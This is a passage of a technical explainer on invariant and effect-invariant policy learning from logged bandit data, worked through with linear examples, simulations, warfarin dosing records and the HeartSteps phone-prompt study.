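In the first row, the residuals have identical distributions, so even a test that compares whole distributions would miss the instability. The relationship between the residuals and X1 differs between hospitals, which one could detect by fitting a separate slope at each hospital. In the last two rows, a test of spread or of whole distributions would succeed. Saengkyongam and colleagues mention a kernel test of whole distributions as an alternative. Their assumption about varied environments holds for this pair, since the full distribution of the reward given X1 and X2 changes, but their usual test does not check for this kind of change.

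The harm from missing the instability also depends on the pair. With g = 1 and g = −1, a fit that counts both hospitals equally gives X1 no weight, so accepting {X1, X2} happens to do no harm. With g = 1/2 and g = 2, the learned rule gives X1 a weight of 0.4, and its average value is 0.676 at the training hospitals but −0.159 at a hospital with g = −1.

Saengkyongam and colleagues propose two ways to choose the test policy. The simpler one runs a separate test for each constant action and lowers the rejection threshold to allow for the number of tests. This avoids a problem with choosing actions by coin toss, where changes in the rewards of different actions can cancel. For example, raising the mean of X2 from 0 to 1 changes the average reward of action 0 by 0.5 and that of action 1 by −0.5. The average reward under a coin toss stays at zero, but the tests with constant actions detect the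 changes and so show that the set with no covariates is unstable. However, they cannot show that {X1, X2} is unstable, as the calculation above demonstrates.

The other way is to search for a revealing test policy. The policy's action probabilities depend on the covariates in S through adjustable coefficients, which the algorithm changes step by step to make the test's p-value as small as possible. It does this on one half of the data and runs the actual test on the other half, because a policy tuned and tested on the same data could make a truly invariant set look unstable by chance. In the linear example, the search could reveal that the policy should depend on X1. This method requires a long computation for every candidate set and leaves only half the data for the final test.

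Policies that depend on covariates also make the regression harder. Under a constant action, the expected reward is linear in X2, but under the policy that chooses action 0 when X2 is positive, it is |X2|/2, which is V-shaped. Suppose three hospitals have a mean X2 of −2, 0 and 2, and we fit a straight line. The average residuals are 0.20, −0.41 and 0.20, so the test rejects {X2} even though the set is invariant.

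The full set of covariates requires no resampling because the logging policy is a policy on that set. The software's choices depended on X1, so the recorded rewards already contain the signal. The average residuals are 0.276 at g = 1 and −0.276 at g = −1, and roughly 100 records from each hospital would usually be enough to reject {X1, X2}.

### From accepted sets to a policy

For each accepted set, the algorithm estimates the expected reward of each action given the covariates in S. It fits a function f by weighted least squares, minimising

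average over environments of [ average over records of (R − f(x, a))² / π₀(a | x) ],

where π₀ is the logging policy and f sees only the covariates in S. In the example, the weights of the three records are 1.25, 5 and 1.25. Because the outer average runs over environments, a large hospital counts no more than a small one.

The weights are necessary whenever the logging policy used a covariate outside S. At the hospital with g = 1, patients with X2 = 0 who received action 0 mostly had a positive X1 and so a high trait. Their average reward is 0.339, but the average would be 0 if every patient with X2 = 0 received action 0. Weighting removes this bias. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the fitted function approaches the correct one as the data grow, provided that the chosen type of function can represent the correct one, the logging probabilities have a positive lower limit, and some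 technical conditions hold.

The policy for a set picks the action with the highest estimated reward for each patient. The algorithm computes this policy for every accepted set, estimates its average reward in the training environments, and returns the policy with the highest estimate. If it accepts no set, it returns no policy, and the hospital has to choose actions another way.

### Why false acceptances matter most

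A statistical test at the 5% level limits how often we reject an invariant set, but not how often we accept a set that isn't invariant. Here, a false acceptance can put a harmful policy into use, whereas in many other applications it only delays a discovery until there is more data.

The final selection makes this worse. Unstable covariates are often informative about the reward in the training environments, so a policy that uses them tends to have a higher estimated reward there. If an unstable set wrongly passes the test, the algorithm is therefore likely to choose it over the invariant ones.

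The hospitals with g = 1 and g = 2 show how easily this can happen. Their correct weights on X1 differ only slightly, at 0.5 and 0.4. Even with the test policy that chooses action 0 when X1 is positive, a test of averages would need more than a thousand resampled records from each hospital to have an 80% chance of rejecting {X1, X2}. With 200 from each, it would accept the set about four times out of five. The rule based on {X1, X2} has an average training reward of about 0.75, compared with 0.40 for {X2}, so the algorithm would then select it and return essentially the same policy as pooled learning.

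Many covariates add to the danger because there are more sets to test, and one false acceptance is enough. If ten unstable sets each had a 10% chance of passing and the tests were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed. Tests on the same records are not independent, so the chance could be lower, but it would still be above 10% unless all ten sets passed on exactly the same samples.

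The method is meant to be cautious, but with the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, the less data there is, the more sets pass the test and the closer the result comes to pooled learning. One remedy is to reject more readily, for example whenever the p-value is below 0.2. This lets fewer unstable sets through but rejects each invariant set, including the most useful one, about 20% of the time. It also does not help with instabilities that the test cannot detect.

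### The cost of searching all sets

With d covariates there are 2ᵈ candidate sets. Ten covariates give 1,024 sets, which is manageable, but thirty give about 1.07 billion. Testing them all at a thousand tests per second would take more than twelve days, and searching for a good test policy for each set would take far longer.

Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One is screening, which discards covariates that do not help predict the reward before testing any sets. This can be done with the Lasso, for instance, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero. If ten of thirty covariates remain, there are only 1,024 sets to test. With unlimited data, screening does not change the result as long as the best invariant set lies within the Markov blanket of the reward.

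With finite data, screening can discard a covariate that becomes valuable only after the invariance test has rejected another one. The second laboratory value, X3 := U + noise, is safe to use. But if g is 10 at a training hospital, X1 reveals the trait almost perfectly, so the best estimate of U gives X3 a weight of only about 0.01. A screening method would probably keep X1 and drop X3. The invariance test then rejects every set with X1, leaving only X2, and the policy's value is 0.399 instead of the 0.691 it would be with X2 and X3.

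The other shortcut is a greedy search, which Saengkyongam and colleagues take from earlier work on prediction by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. It starts with no covariates and at each step tests every set that differs from the current one by one covariate. If the test accepts any of these sets, the search moves to the accepted set with the highest expected reward. Otherwise, it moves to the set with the largest p-value. With thirty covariates, each step needs only thirty tests. But because each step compares only sets that are one covariate away, the search can miss an invariant set that it could reach only through less promising ones.

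### Estimating which covariates affect the reward

The same tests can also help identify causes. A covariate is called a causal ancestor of the reward if it affects the reward directly or through other variables, not counting effects that pass through the action. In the linear example, X2 is an ancestor, while X1 and X3 are not. Saengkyongam and colleagues estimate the ancestors as the covariates that appear in every accepted set. This extends Peters and colleagues' procedure for finding causes to data recorded under a logging policy and to systems with hidden variables.

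If an invariant set exists and the tests have an error rate of α in large samples, the estimate contains only ancestors with a limiting probability of at least 1 − α. The proof uses the fact that an invariant set remains invariant when we remove all covariates that are not ancestors, so at least one invariant set consists only of ancestors. The test accepts this set with a limiting probability of at least 1 − α. When it does, the covariates common to all accepted sets must lie within this set, so they are all ancestors. The guarantee needs no correction for the number of sets because it depends on a single test.

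When the environment shifts the mean of X2, for example, the invariant sets are {X2} and {X2, X3}, and their intersection is {X2}. If the algorithm also accepts {X1, X2} by mistake, the intersection is still {X2}. In general, a false acceptance can remove covariates from the estimate but cannot add any.

But the estimate can easily be incomplete. If no environment shifts X2, the empty set is invariant too, so the invariant sets have no covariate in common, even though X2 affects the reward. The same happens in the example with two medical tests, where {X1, X4} and {X2, X3} are both invariant but don't overlap. When there are too few records to reject the invariance of any set, the algorithm returns no ancestors, while the policy search on the same records is likely to return a policy that uses every covariate that seemed helpful in training.

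## Simulated bandits and the warfarin dosing study

Saengkyongam and colleagues ran two simulations in which they knew the invariant set, and then applied their method to the records of warfarin patients.

### Regret in unseen environments

The simulated bandit is the linear example with three actions and a new reward formula:

R := bₐX2 + cₐU + noise, for action a

Each environment has its own g, which links X1 to the trait U, and its own m, the mean of X2. Saengkyongam and colleagues drew the reward coefficients b and c for each action from a standard normal distribution, and g and m from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. They kept the same values for all runs.

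The logging policy uses both covariates. To build it, the researchers simulated records with random actions, fitted a linear model of each action's reward, and gave each action a probability proportional to the exponential of half its predicted reward. For example, predicted rewards of 2, 0 and 0 lead to probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The records therefore include all three actions but favour those with higher predicted rewards.

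In the first simulation, the researchers took {X2} as the invariant set instead of searching for one. They trained one policy on X2 alone and another on X1 and X2, using 10,000 records from either two or six environments. They computed each policy's regret relative to the best policy for each of many unseen environments, and plotted it against the distance between the new environment's pair (g, m) and the average pair in training.

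The regret of the policy that uses only X2 stays below a fixed level at any distance from the training environments. The other policy's regret has no such limit, so the difference can be large far from those environments.

For any patient, the largest value of bₐX2 + cₐU over the actions is at most the largest bₐX2 plus the largest cₐU. The average reward of a correctly trained policy on X2 equals the average of the largest bₐX2, so its regret is at most the average of the largest cₐU. This limit is the same in every environment because it depends only on the trait U, whose distribution doesn't change. In the linear example with two actions, the limit is 0.798.

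The linear example also shows that distance alone does not determine regret. Suppose we train the sum rule (action 0 when X1 + X2 is positive) at g = 1 and m = 0. The next table gives its regret in three new environments, all at distance 2 from the training environment.

| g | m | Regret of the sum rule | Regret of the invariant rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.457 |
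| −1 | 0 | 0.921 | 0.292 |

The sum rule has the lower regret in two of the three environments but by far the highest regret in the table. Its regret has no upper limit if g and m can both be extreme. It is 3.78 at g = −20 and m = 10, and 31.6 at g = −200 and m = 100. Action 0 is best for nearly everyone in these environments, but X1 varies so widely that it often outweighs X2 in the sum. The invariant rule has almost no regret there.

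Saengkyongam and colleagues present the plot as support for their theorem that the best invariant policy has the highest robust value. But robust value is based on the lowest reward, and ranking policies by lowest reward can give a different order from ranking them by highest regret. In the linear example, if g ranges from 0 to 2 and m is 0, the invariant rule has a better robust value than the sum rule (0.399 compared with 0.282) but a higher maximum regret (0.419 compared with 0.117). The simulation therefore illustrates the danger of an unstable covariate more directly than it illustrates the theorem.

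### How many records the invariance test needs

The second simulation checks whether the invariance test can find {X2} from the data alone. The researchers generated between 1,000 and 81,000 records from several environments and tested all four subsets of the two covariates. They repeated this 500 times and recorded how often the test accepted each subset.

The test accepts {X2} at a high rate for every sample size. Its acceptance rates for the empty set, {X1} and {X1, X2} fall gradually as the number of records grows. They fall faster when the same total number of records comes from more training environments.

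More environments could help for at least two reasons. First, two environments may happen to have similar values of g, which makes the instability of X1 hard to see, but six are unlikely to all have similar values. Second, more environments can increase the total size of the resamples. An early version of the algorithm draws the square root of the number of records in each environment, so 81,000 records would give about 400 resampled records in total for two environments and about 700 for six.

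A 5% test should accept {X2} about 95% of the time, but the acceptance rate was higher with fewer environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues attribute this to the test using an estimated regression instead of the true one. With two environments, a fitted line can pass close to the average of both and so hide part of a chance difference between them. When they repeated the experiment with the true regression, the acceptance rate was about 95%. With 500 repetitions, the standard error of this rate is only about one percentage point.

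The falling acceptance rate for {X1, X2} suggests that the test policy for this set depended on the covariates, as the logging policy does. If the test policy had always chosen the same action, a test of average residuals could not have detected the instability, as in the linear example.

Neither simulation covers the whole method. The first starts from a known invariant set, and the second measures acceptance rates but not the reward of the policy the algorithm would finally choose.

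The simulated data also satisfy the theory's main assumptions by design. The reward function is fixed, no environment changes the trait, and the logging probabilities are known. Such a simulation can reveal an error in a proof or a program and show how much data a test needs under the chosen coefficients, but it cannot show that hospitals behave like the model. Thams (2022), in *Causality and Distribution Shift*, acknowledges that the stability of causal relations is only an assumption and that building it into a concrete model may over-simplify. He still finds it plausible that causal effects are more stable than confounding, but evidence for that has to come from real data.

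### Turning warfarin records into a bandit

Too much warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little leaves the patient at risk of blood clots. Researchers often use warfarin dosing to test methods for learning policies from past data. *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (Huang, Downs and Rahmani, 2024) is one example. One reason researchers choose this problem is an unusual data set from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which covers about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents and includes the dose that turned out to be right for each patient.

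Knowing a patient's right dose lets researchers score doses that the patient never received. Saengkyongam and colleagues divided the doses into three groups of equal size (low, medium and high) and represented each group by its median. The reward depends on the distance between the chosen group's median and the patient's right dose. For example, suppose the medians are 20, 30 and 45 mg per week. For a patient who needs 28 mg, the low dose is off by 8 mg, the medium dose by 2 mg and the high dose by 17 mg.

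The reward thus measures dosing error rather than a medical outcome such as a bleed or a clot. The study defines it with the same formula at every hospital, so it does not test whether real outcomes follow the same reward function across hospitals. The relation between a patient's record and the right dose can still vary, for instance because of differences in diet.

The printed formula for the reward is |Y − m(a)|, where Y is the right dose and m(a) is the median for action a, so the worst dose gets the highest reward. A minus sign is probably missing, since the simulated logging policy favours doses close to the predicted one. The same formula appears in an early and a later version of the preprint, so anyone who reuses the study should check the sign in the journal version or the code. If the program maximised the printed quantity, the policies that score better in the comparisons below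 would be the ones that chose worse doses.

The covariates are the ten recorded features that best predict the right dose: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic. The researchers chose them by permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values worsens the predictions. With ten features, they could test all 1,024 subsets.

The data set does not record the continent, so the researchers sorted the 21 research groups by racial composition into four clusters, which serve as the environments. They believe the clusters roughly correspond to continents. The clusters necessarily differ in their mix of races, but race is one of the ten features. If the right dose for a given record is the same everywhere, this difference is only a covariate shift, and largely harmless.

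Finally, the researchers simulated a logging policy so that the records would contain only one dose per patient. They predicted each patient's right dose from body-mass index (BMI) and gave each dose level a probability proportional to exp(1/(2D)), where D is the distance between the prediction and the median for that level.

This formula usually gives the three doses similar probabilities. With the medians above and a prediction of 32 mg, the probabilities are 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. But if the prediction is 30.05 mg, the medium dose is almost certain, and each of the other doses has a probability of about 1 in 21,000. A record with one of those unlikely doses would receive a very large weight in the analysis. The theory requires a positive lower limit on these probabilities, which the formula meets only if no prediction equals a median.

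### Three methods with similar results

The researchers compared three ways of learning a policy:

- The invariant method tests every set of features, keeps the 20 sets with the largest p-values and fits a policy on each. It then selects the three sets with the highest reward in cross-validation.
- The predictive method skips the invariance test and selects the three sets with the highest reward from all sets.
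- The all-feature method fits one policy on all ten features.

They trained each method on three environments, measured its expected reward in the fourth, and repeated this until every environment had served once as the test. All three methods had similar rewards in all four environments.

The method keeps the 20 sets with the largest p-values, whereas the algorithm as described in theory keeps every set that passes a fixed threshold. Ranking helps when there are few records, because a threshold would then let through many unstable sets, while ranking keeps only about 2% of the 1,024. It also ensures that the method returns a policy. But the method would return one even if the test rejected all 1,024 sets, so being in the top 20 is no evidence that a set is invariant.

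The ranking can also discard good sets. The p-value of a truly invariant set is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the order among invariant sets is mostly random. If the 20 places were filled from 100 invariant sets alone, the most useful set would have about a one in five chance of being kept.

Saengkyongam and colleagues conclude that the test environments may not differ much from the training environments. In an early version of the paper, they wrote instead that predictive models are also invariant here. Both explanations fit the theory, which predicts that pooled learning is already optimal when the recorded features account for the environment's influence. The records include two genetic factors that strongly affect the right dose, so the most important potential hidden variables may have been recorded.

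Another possible explanation is that the three dose levels are coarse. With the medians in the example, the medium dose is closest for anyone who needs between 25 and 37.5 mg, so a change between continents that moved a patient's need from 28 to 34 mg would not change the best action. The invariance test may also have had too little power to separate stable sets from unstable ones, which would make the 20 sets a fairly arbitrary selection.

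The researchers also suggest that one can gain the stability of an invariant policy without giving up reward. The result supports this only for data in which ignoring the environments was harmless too. It gives no indication of what the method would cost where an unstable feature is very informative, and four test environments cannot reveal much about the worst case. The finding is therefore not evidence against the theory, but it provides no example of a real shift that an invariant policy handled better. (In later work, Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2024), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, turned to data from a mobile-health intervention.)

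### Race or a gene

The researchers also used the accepted sets to look for causal ancestors of the reward. At a confidence level of 5%, the algorithm returned none, which means no feature appeared in every accepted set. They note that this can happen when features are highly correlated.

They obtained more information from a defining set, a small group of features such that every accepted set contains at least one of them. The defining set of size two consists of race and VKORC1, a gene for part of an enzyme that warfarin blocks, so the test rejected every set that contained neither.

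Every set that the test accepts contains race or the gene. The original procedure relies on the test accepting a set that consists only of causal ancestors, so at least one of the two is a causal ancestor, with the same statistical confidence as in that procedure.

The result does not show which of the two it is. Some variants of VKORC1 are more common in some populations, so race can partly stand in for the gene when the gene is missing. Race is also likely to appear because the researchers designed the environments as clusters that differ in racial composition, so a set with neither race nor the gene leaves differences in average dose between the clusters unexplained. The finding agrees with what pharmacologists already know about the gene, which is a useful check on the method.

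### An artificial predictor that changes its meaning

To create a case in which invariance matters, Saengkyongam and colleagues altered the warfarin data. They first fitted a linear formula that predicts the right dose from the two genetic features. They then removed these features from the records and replaced them with a single new feature:

new feature = g × (genetic prediction of the dose),

where g differs between environments. The genes are now the hidden variable, and the new feature plays the role of X1 in the linear example.

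For example, suppose a patient's genes raise the predicted dose by 6 mg. The new feature is 6 where g is 1, but −6 where g is −1. A policy trained where g is 1 would treat the value −6 as a sign that the patient needs less warfarin. Unlike X1, the new feature contains no noise. Within a single environment, it is therefore as informative as the genetic prediction (unless g is 0), so a learner that ignores the environments is likely to rely heavily on it.

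The logging policy now used both BMI and the new feature. The researchers added a fourth method to the comparison, an oracle that is given the identity of the unstable feature and selects the best three feature sets that exclude it. Nine features give 512 possible sets, half of which contain the unstable one.

In most of the held-out environments, the invariant method had a higher expected reward than the predictive and all-feature methods and almost matched the oracle. The predictive and all-feature methods relied on the new feature, which the invariant method usually dropped because of the invariance test.

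The exception was environment 3, where the invariant method failed to exclude the new feature. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the feature's instability may have been too weak for the test to detect in the other three environments, which served as training data. For instance, if g were 0.9, 1 and 1.2 in training, the feature would have almost the same meaning in all three environments, but it could have the opposite meaning in environment 3.

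Limited data make such a failure more likely. The four environments average about 1,425 patients each. Under the square-root condition in the test's theory, a resample from an environment of that size should contain fewer than about 38 records. A few unstable sets among the 20 candidates can then displace the stable ones in the final selection, and a hospital would have no oracle for detecting the error.

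This experiment is more demanding than the simulations because the patients, their remaining features and their correct doses are real. The features are naturally correlated, and the method has to search hundreds of feature sets instead of four. But the researchers designed the instability themselves, in the form the theory describes. The experiment therefore shows that the complete method can find and remove such a feature from realistic records, but not how often real medical records contain one.

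Hiding the genes may also mean that no invariant set exists. The clusters differ in racial composition, so they probably also differ in how common the genetic variants are. If race and the other features do not fully account for this difference, the environment affects a hidden cause of the reward, and no set can be exactly invariant. The invariant method's good results in most environments would then come from sets that are stable enough to be useful without being exactly invariant.

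### P-values and performance in a new environment

The researchers also used the altered data to check whether sets with larger p-values lead to better policies in a new environment. Some sets contain more useful information than others and lead to higher rewards in every environment, which could make a simple comparison of p-values with rewards misleading. The researchers therefore divided the sets into four groups by their reward in the training environments and compared p-values with rewards only within each group.

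Within the groups, policies based on sets with larger p-values tended to have higher rewards in the held-out environment. The relation was strongest for environment 4, which also had the largest gap between the invariant method and the methods that ignore environments. This gives some support to ranking sets by p-value, since sets that look equally good in training can perform differently in other environments.

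Saengkyongam and colleagues interpret a larger p-value as a higher degree of invariance, but a p-value also depends on sample size and noise. A set can have a large p-value because its relation to the reward is stable or because the data are too noisy to reveal a change. Among truly invariant sets, differences in p-value are mostly due to chance. Much of the observed relation between p-value and performance could come from the difference between sets with the artificial feature and sets without it. If so, the result would show that the test detects this feature, but a p-value of 0.8 would not imply better performance than one of 0.4.

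## When only the effect of an action is invariant

Removing the genes from the warfarin records may have left no invariant set, because genetic variants are more common in some populations than in others. Full invariance cannot handle this kind of shift, in which the environment changes a hidden variable that directly affects the reward. In *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, Saengkyongam and colleagues define a weaker property, effect-invariance, which can still hold under such a change.

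### A new mean for the hidden trait

In the linear example, the trait U has mean 0 at every hospital. Suppose its mean is 1 at a new hospital. The rule that uses only X2 (action 0 if X2 is positive, otherwise action 1) still earns 0.399, because it gives each action to half the patients, and the change adds 1 to the expected reward of those given action 0 and subtracts 1 from that of those given action 1. But giving everyone action 0 now earns 1, so the rule is no longer even guaranteed to do at least as well as any constant action. The best rule on X2 at this hospital chooses action 0 whenever X2 is above −2, which covers about 98% of patients and earns 1.008.

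The mean of X1 moves from 0 to g at the new hospital, but someone who doesn't know the sign of g cannot tell from the covariates whether the trait has become higher or lower.

The harm arises because a high U makes action 0 better and action 1 worse. Suppose instead that U adds the same amount to the reward under both actions:

R := X2/2 + U + noise, for action 0

R := −X2/2 + U + noise, for action 1

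U could now be a patient's general fitness, which helps recovery under either treatment. The table compares expected rewards in the two versions.

| Mean of U | Original: X2 rule | Original: always action 0 | Modified: X2 rule | Modified: always action 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.399 | −1 | −0.601 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0 | 0.399 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 1 | 1.399 | 1 |

In the modified version, the distribution of the reward given X2 differs between hospitals, so there is no invariant set. With enough data, an algorithm that searches for one would reject every set and return no policy. But the expected reward of action 0 exceeds that of action 1 by exactly X2 at every hospital, so the best action for each patient stays the same, and the X2 rule always earns 0.399 more than a constant action.

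### The definition

Let Qₑ(x, a) be the expected reward in environment e of giving action a to everyone whose covariates in S have the values x. Pick any action a₀ as a baseline. The effect of action a is

τₑ(x, a) = Qₑ(x, a) − Qₑ(x, a₀).

Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect. The set S is effect-invariant if τₑ is the same function in every environment. The choice of baseline doesn't matter, because the gap between any two actions is the difference between their effects.

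An equivalent condition is that the expected reward splits into two parts:

Qₑ(x, a) = ψ(x, a) + ν(x, e).

Only the first part, ψ, depends on the action, and only the second, ν, depends on the environment. If S is effect-invariant, we can take ν to be the expected reward of the baseline action and ψ to be the effect. Conversely, if the expected reward splits this way, subtracting the baseline's expected reward cancels ν, so S is effect-invariant. In the modified example with action 1 as the baseline, ψ(x, 0) is x, and ν is −x/2 plus the mean of U.

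Every invariant set is also effect-invariant, since a fixed reward distribution implies fixed differences. The reverse does not hold in a model from the paper with two environments and one covariate. For a patient with covariate x, the expected outcome without treatment is 2 + 1.5x in one environment and −2 + 0.5x in the other, but treatment adds 1 + x in both. On a sample from this model, a test of full invariance gave a p-value of 0.01 and a test of effect-invariance gave 0.64.

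Effect-invariance depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of bleeding, from 20% to 10% at one hospital and from 40% to 20% at another. The treatment is better at both, but its effect is 10 percentage points at the first and 20 at the second, so a test for effect-invariance would reject a harmless set of covariates. A weaker property would require only that the best action stay the same. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) uses a similar idea in reinforcement learning, looking for a representation on which one policy is optimal in all training environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that this weaker property is not enough for their guarantees. For example, choosing between two sets of covariates requires knowing how much better the best action is, not only which action it is.

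### Where effect-invariant sets come from

In a structural causal model, the property can arise when the reward has the form

R := f(X, U, A) + gₑ(X, U, noise).

Here gₑ is a function that can differ between environments. It is unrelated to the number g in the linear example. The environment can therefore affect the reward directly, which the earlier theory ruled out. If a hospital adds two points to every patient's score, only gₑ changes, but if it doubles every score, f also changes and the effects of actions double.

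The covariates that appear in f form an effect-invariant set if they are independent of the hidden variables in f in every environment, and if the distribution of those hidden variables is the same across environments. Hidden variables that appear only in gₑ may change freely.

The definition requires no graph, only that the covariates precede the action and that the action depends on nothing else that affects the reward. A graph would not help much anyway. If the environment has an arrow into the reward, no set of covariates d-separates the two, and the arrow does not show whether the environment shifts the reward of every action by the same amount. That depends on the form of the reward function, so Saengkyongam and colleagues test for it in data.

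If the effects are stable, even by coincidence, then every policy on S has a stable gain over the baseline action for each x. The theory therefore doesn't require faithfulness, the assumption that stability in the data is never a coincidence.

### The guarantee for a new environment

The algorithm has records from the training environments and the covariates of patients in a new environment, but not their outcomes. For each effect-invariant set, it finds the policy that picks the action with the largest effect. It then computes how much each policy would gain among the new patients and uses the one that would gain the most. It can do this without their outcomes because the effects carry over from training.

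Those covariates can solve a problem from the earlier theory. In the example with two medical tests, {X1, X4} was the better set at the training hospital, but {X2, X3} was better at the new one. The new hospital's records show which laboratory tests it uses, so the algorithm would calculate a value of 0.428 for {X1, X4} and 0.678 for {X2, X3}, and switch to {X2, X3}.

The guarantee has two parts. The first assumes that an effect-invariant set exists and that every set that is effect-invariant in training remains effect-invariant in the new environment. The chosen policy then does at least as well there as any constant action. The argument is the same as for full invariance, with effects in place of rewards.

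The second part concerns the worst case among all environments with the same distribution of covariates as the new one. It now compares policies by their gain over the baseline action rather than by their reward. A hospital's general level of reward can shift without limit, so if policies were compared by reward, a single hospital with very sick patients could determine the worst case for every policy. Within any one hospital, gain and reward rank policies the same way.

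The chosen policy has the highest worst-case gain of all policies if the remaining covariates are useless for choosing actions in one of these environments. The policy's gain is the same throughout the class, because neither the effects nor the covariates' distribution changes, and no policy can gain more in the environment where the remaining covariates are useless. This condition serves the same purpose as the confounding-removing environments in the earlier theorem and is similarly hard to satisfy.

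An unstable covariate is also easier to miss in training when only effect-invariance is required. In the original example, {X1, X2} is exactly effect-invariant across the hospitals with g = 1/2 and g = 2, so even a perfect test of effect-invariance would accept the set. A test of full invariance could detect the difference in scatter between these hospitals.

### A test that compares fitted effects

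Saengkyongam and colleagues propose two tests for the case of two actions. Let T be 1 if a patient received the treatment and 0 for the baseline action. The first test assumes that the effect of the treatment is linear in the covariates of S. It models the reward as the sum of three parts:

- a main effect, which is linear in all covariates and has its own coefficients in each environment,
- T times a linear function of the covariates in S that all environments share,
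- T times a linear function of the covariates in S that differs between environments.

The set S is effect-invariant if the third part is zero. The test proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a reference policy on S, such as a coin toss, and subtract its probability of treatment from T. With a coin toss, T becomes 1/2 or −1/2.
2. Weight each record by the reference probability of its action divided by the logging probability.
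3. Fit the model by weighted least squares.
4. Check whether the coefficients in the third part are further from zero than chance would explain. This is a Wald test, which compares estimates with their estimated variances and covariances. (The printed formula uses the covariance matrix where a Wald test needs its inverse, so anyone reusing the test should check the published code.)

The first two steps protect the test against a wrong model of the main effect. In the weighted data, every patient's treatment is assigned as if by a coin toss, so the centred T has mean zero at all values of the covariates. T is therefore uncorrelated with anything the main-effect model misses, and errors in that model do not distort the estimated effect.

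In the linear example, let action 1 be the baseline. In the original version, the effect of action 0 for the set {X2} is X2 plus twice the mean of U. If U has a mean of 0 at one hospital and 1 at another, the intercepts would be 0 and 2, and the test would reject the set. In the modified version, the effect is X2 at both hospitals, and the test would accept the set about 95% of the time.

This test also detects an instability that the residual test could miss. In the original version, the residuals had identical distributions at g = 1 and g = −1 under a constant action. The effect of action 0 given both covariates is X2 + X1 at the first hospital and X2 − X1 at the second, so comparing the slopes on X1 reveals the difference.

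### A test without linear effects

The second test allows effects of any shape. It replaces each patient's reward with a pseudo-outcome, a number whose average equals the effect of treatment.

1. Split the records into two parts. On the first, fit a model μₑ(x, t) of the expected reward in each environment, and a model of the logging probabilities if nobody recorded them.
2. For each patient in the second part, start from the predicted effect μₑ(x, 1) − μₑ(x, 0). If the patient was treated, add the prediction error divided by the probability of treatment. If not, subtract the prediction error divided by the probability of no treatment.
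3. Test whether the average pseudo-outcome, given the covariates in S, differs between environments.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.6 with treatment and 0.4 without, and the probability of treatment is 0.8. A treated patient with a reward of 1 gets the pseudo-outcome 0.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 0.7. An untreated patient with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.2 − 0.1/0.2 = −0.3. Single values are noisy, but their average is correct if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are right. Statisticians call this double robustness. In a randomised trial the probabilities are known, so even a poor reward model does not bias the result.

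For the third step, Saengkyongam and colleagues test the covariance between the pseudo-outcomes and the environment after accounting for the covariates in S. The test has the correct error rate but can miss differences, because this covariance can be zero even when the averages differ.

Neither test covers records from algorithms that learn while they run, although the theoretical guarantee does allow such records.

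### Merging records from hospitals with different habits

Once a set has passed, the algorithm merges the training records to estimate its effect. The estimate has to account for differences in how hospitals choose treatments, or the shift in the general level will distort it.

Suppose that, in the modified example, U has a mean of 1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B. Hospital A gives action 1 to 80% of its patients and hospital B to 20%, regardless of their covariates. In the merged records, most patients with action 1 therefore come from the hospital where everyone does better. Their average reward is 0.6 − X2/2, compared with X2/2 − 0.6 for action 0. A learner that compared these averages would choose action 0 only when X2 is above 1.2, and its gain over a constant action would fall from 0.399 to 0.194. Weighting each record by the inverse of its own hospital's logging probability removes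 the error.

### Simulations of the tests

Saengkyongam and colleagues checked both tests on a model with three covariates and two hidden variables. The treatment's effect is 1 + X2/2 + U1/2, where U1 is one of the hidden variables. The only effect-invariant set is {X2}. Each run had two training environments, between 1,000 and 8,000 records, and a known logging policy that used all three covariates. They drew the coefficients that differ between environments, including the general level of the reward, uniformly between −3 and 3. They repeated the experiment with a nonlinear main effect, and then with a nonlinear treatment effect as well.

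| Version | Wald test | Pseudo-outcome test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything linear | correct error rate, higher power | correct error rate |
| Nonlinear main effect | correct error rate, much lower power than before, still slightly better than the other test | correct error rate |
| Nonlinear main effect and treatment effect | wrong error rate | correct error rate |

A correct error rate means the test rejected {X2} in about 5% of runs. Both tests rejected the other sets more often as the number of records grew. The theory predicts the kind of failure in the last row. If the true effect is curved and X2 has a different distribution in each environment, the best-fitting straight lines differ even though the curve is the same.

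### Phone messages that suggest a walk

The evidence from people comes from HeartSteps, a programme that encourages physical activity through a smartphone app. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, its first version was for sedentary adults, who wore a wrist activity tracker and received suggestions to interrupt their sitting or walk for about ten minutes.

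The first trial lasted 42 days and had 37 participants. Up to five times a day, about two and a half hours apart, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion. It sent none if the person was unavailable, for instance because they were already walking. The logging policy therefore used no hidden information about the participants, as the theory requires.

Saengkyongam and colleagues treated each person as an environment. They kept the 27 people who had ever used the app, who had an average of 160 decisions each. The action was whether to send a suggestion, and the reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. On this scale, an equal effect means roughly that a suggestion multiplies everyone's steps by the same factor, which is more plausible than adding the same number of steps for active and inactive people.

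Four features could influence the effect: the time of day, the person's location (home, work or elsewhere), how often they used the app, and how much their step count at that time of day had varied over the past week. Every set of these features had a p-value below 0.05 in the test for full invariance, so the older method could not have used any of them. Five sets passed the Wald test of effect-invariance.

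| Features in the set | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Time of day | 0.61 |
| Time of day, step variation | 0.58 |
| Step variation | 0.53 |
| Time of day, location | 0.09 |
| Time of day, location, step variation | 0.08 |

All eight sets that contain app use had p-values close to zero, so the way a suggestion's effect depends on app use seems to differ from person to person. The sets with location passed only narrowly, and the set of time of day and location failed when the researchers left out one person.

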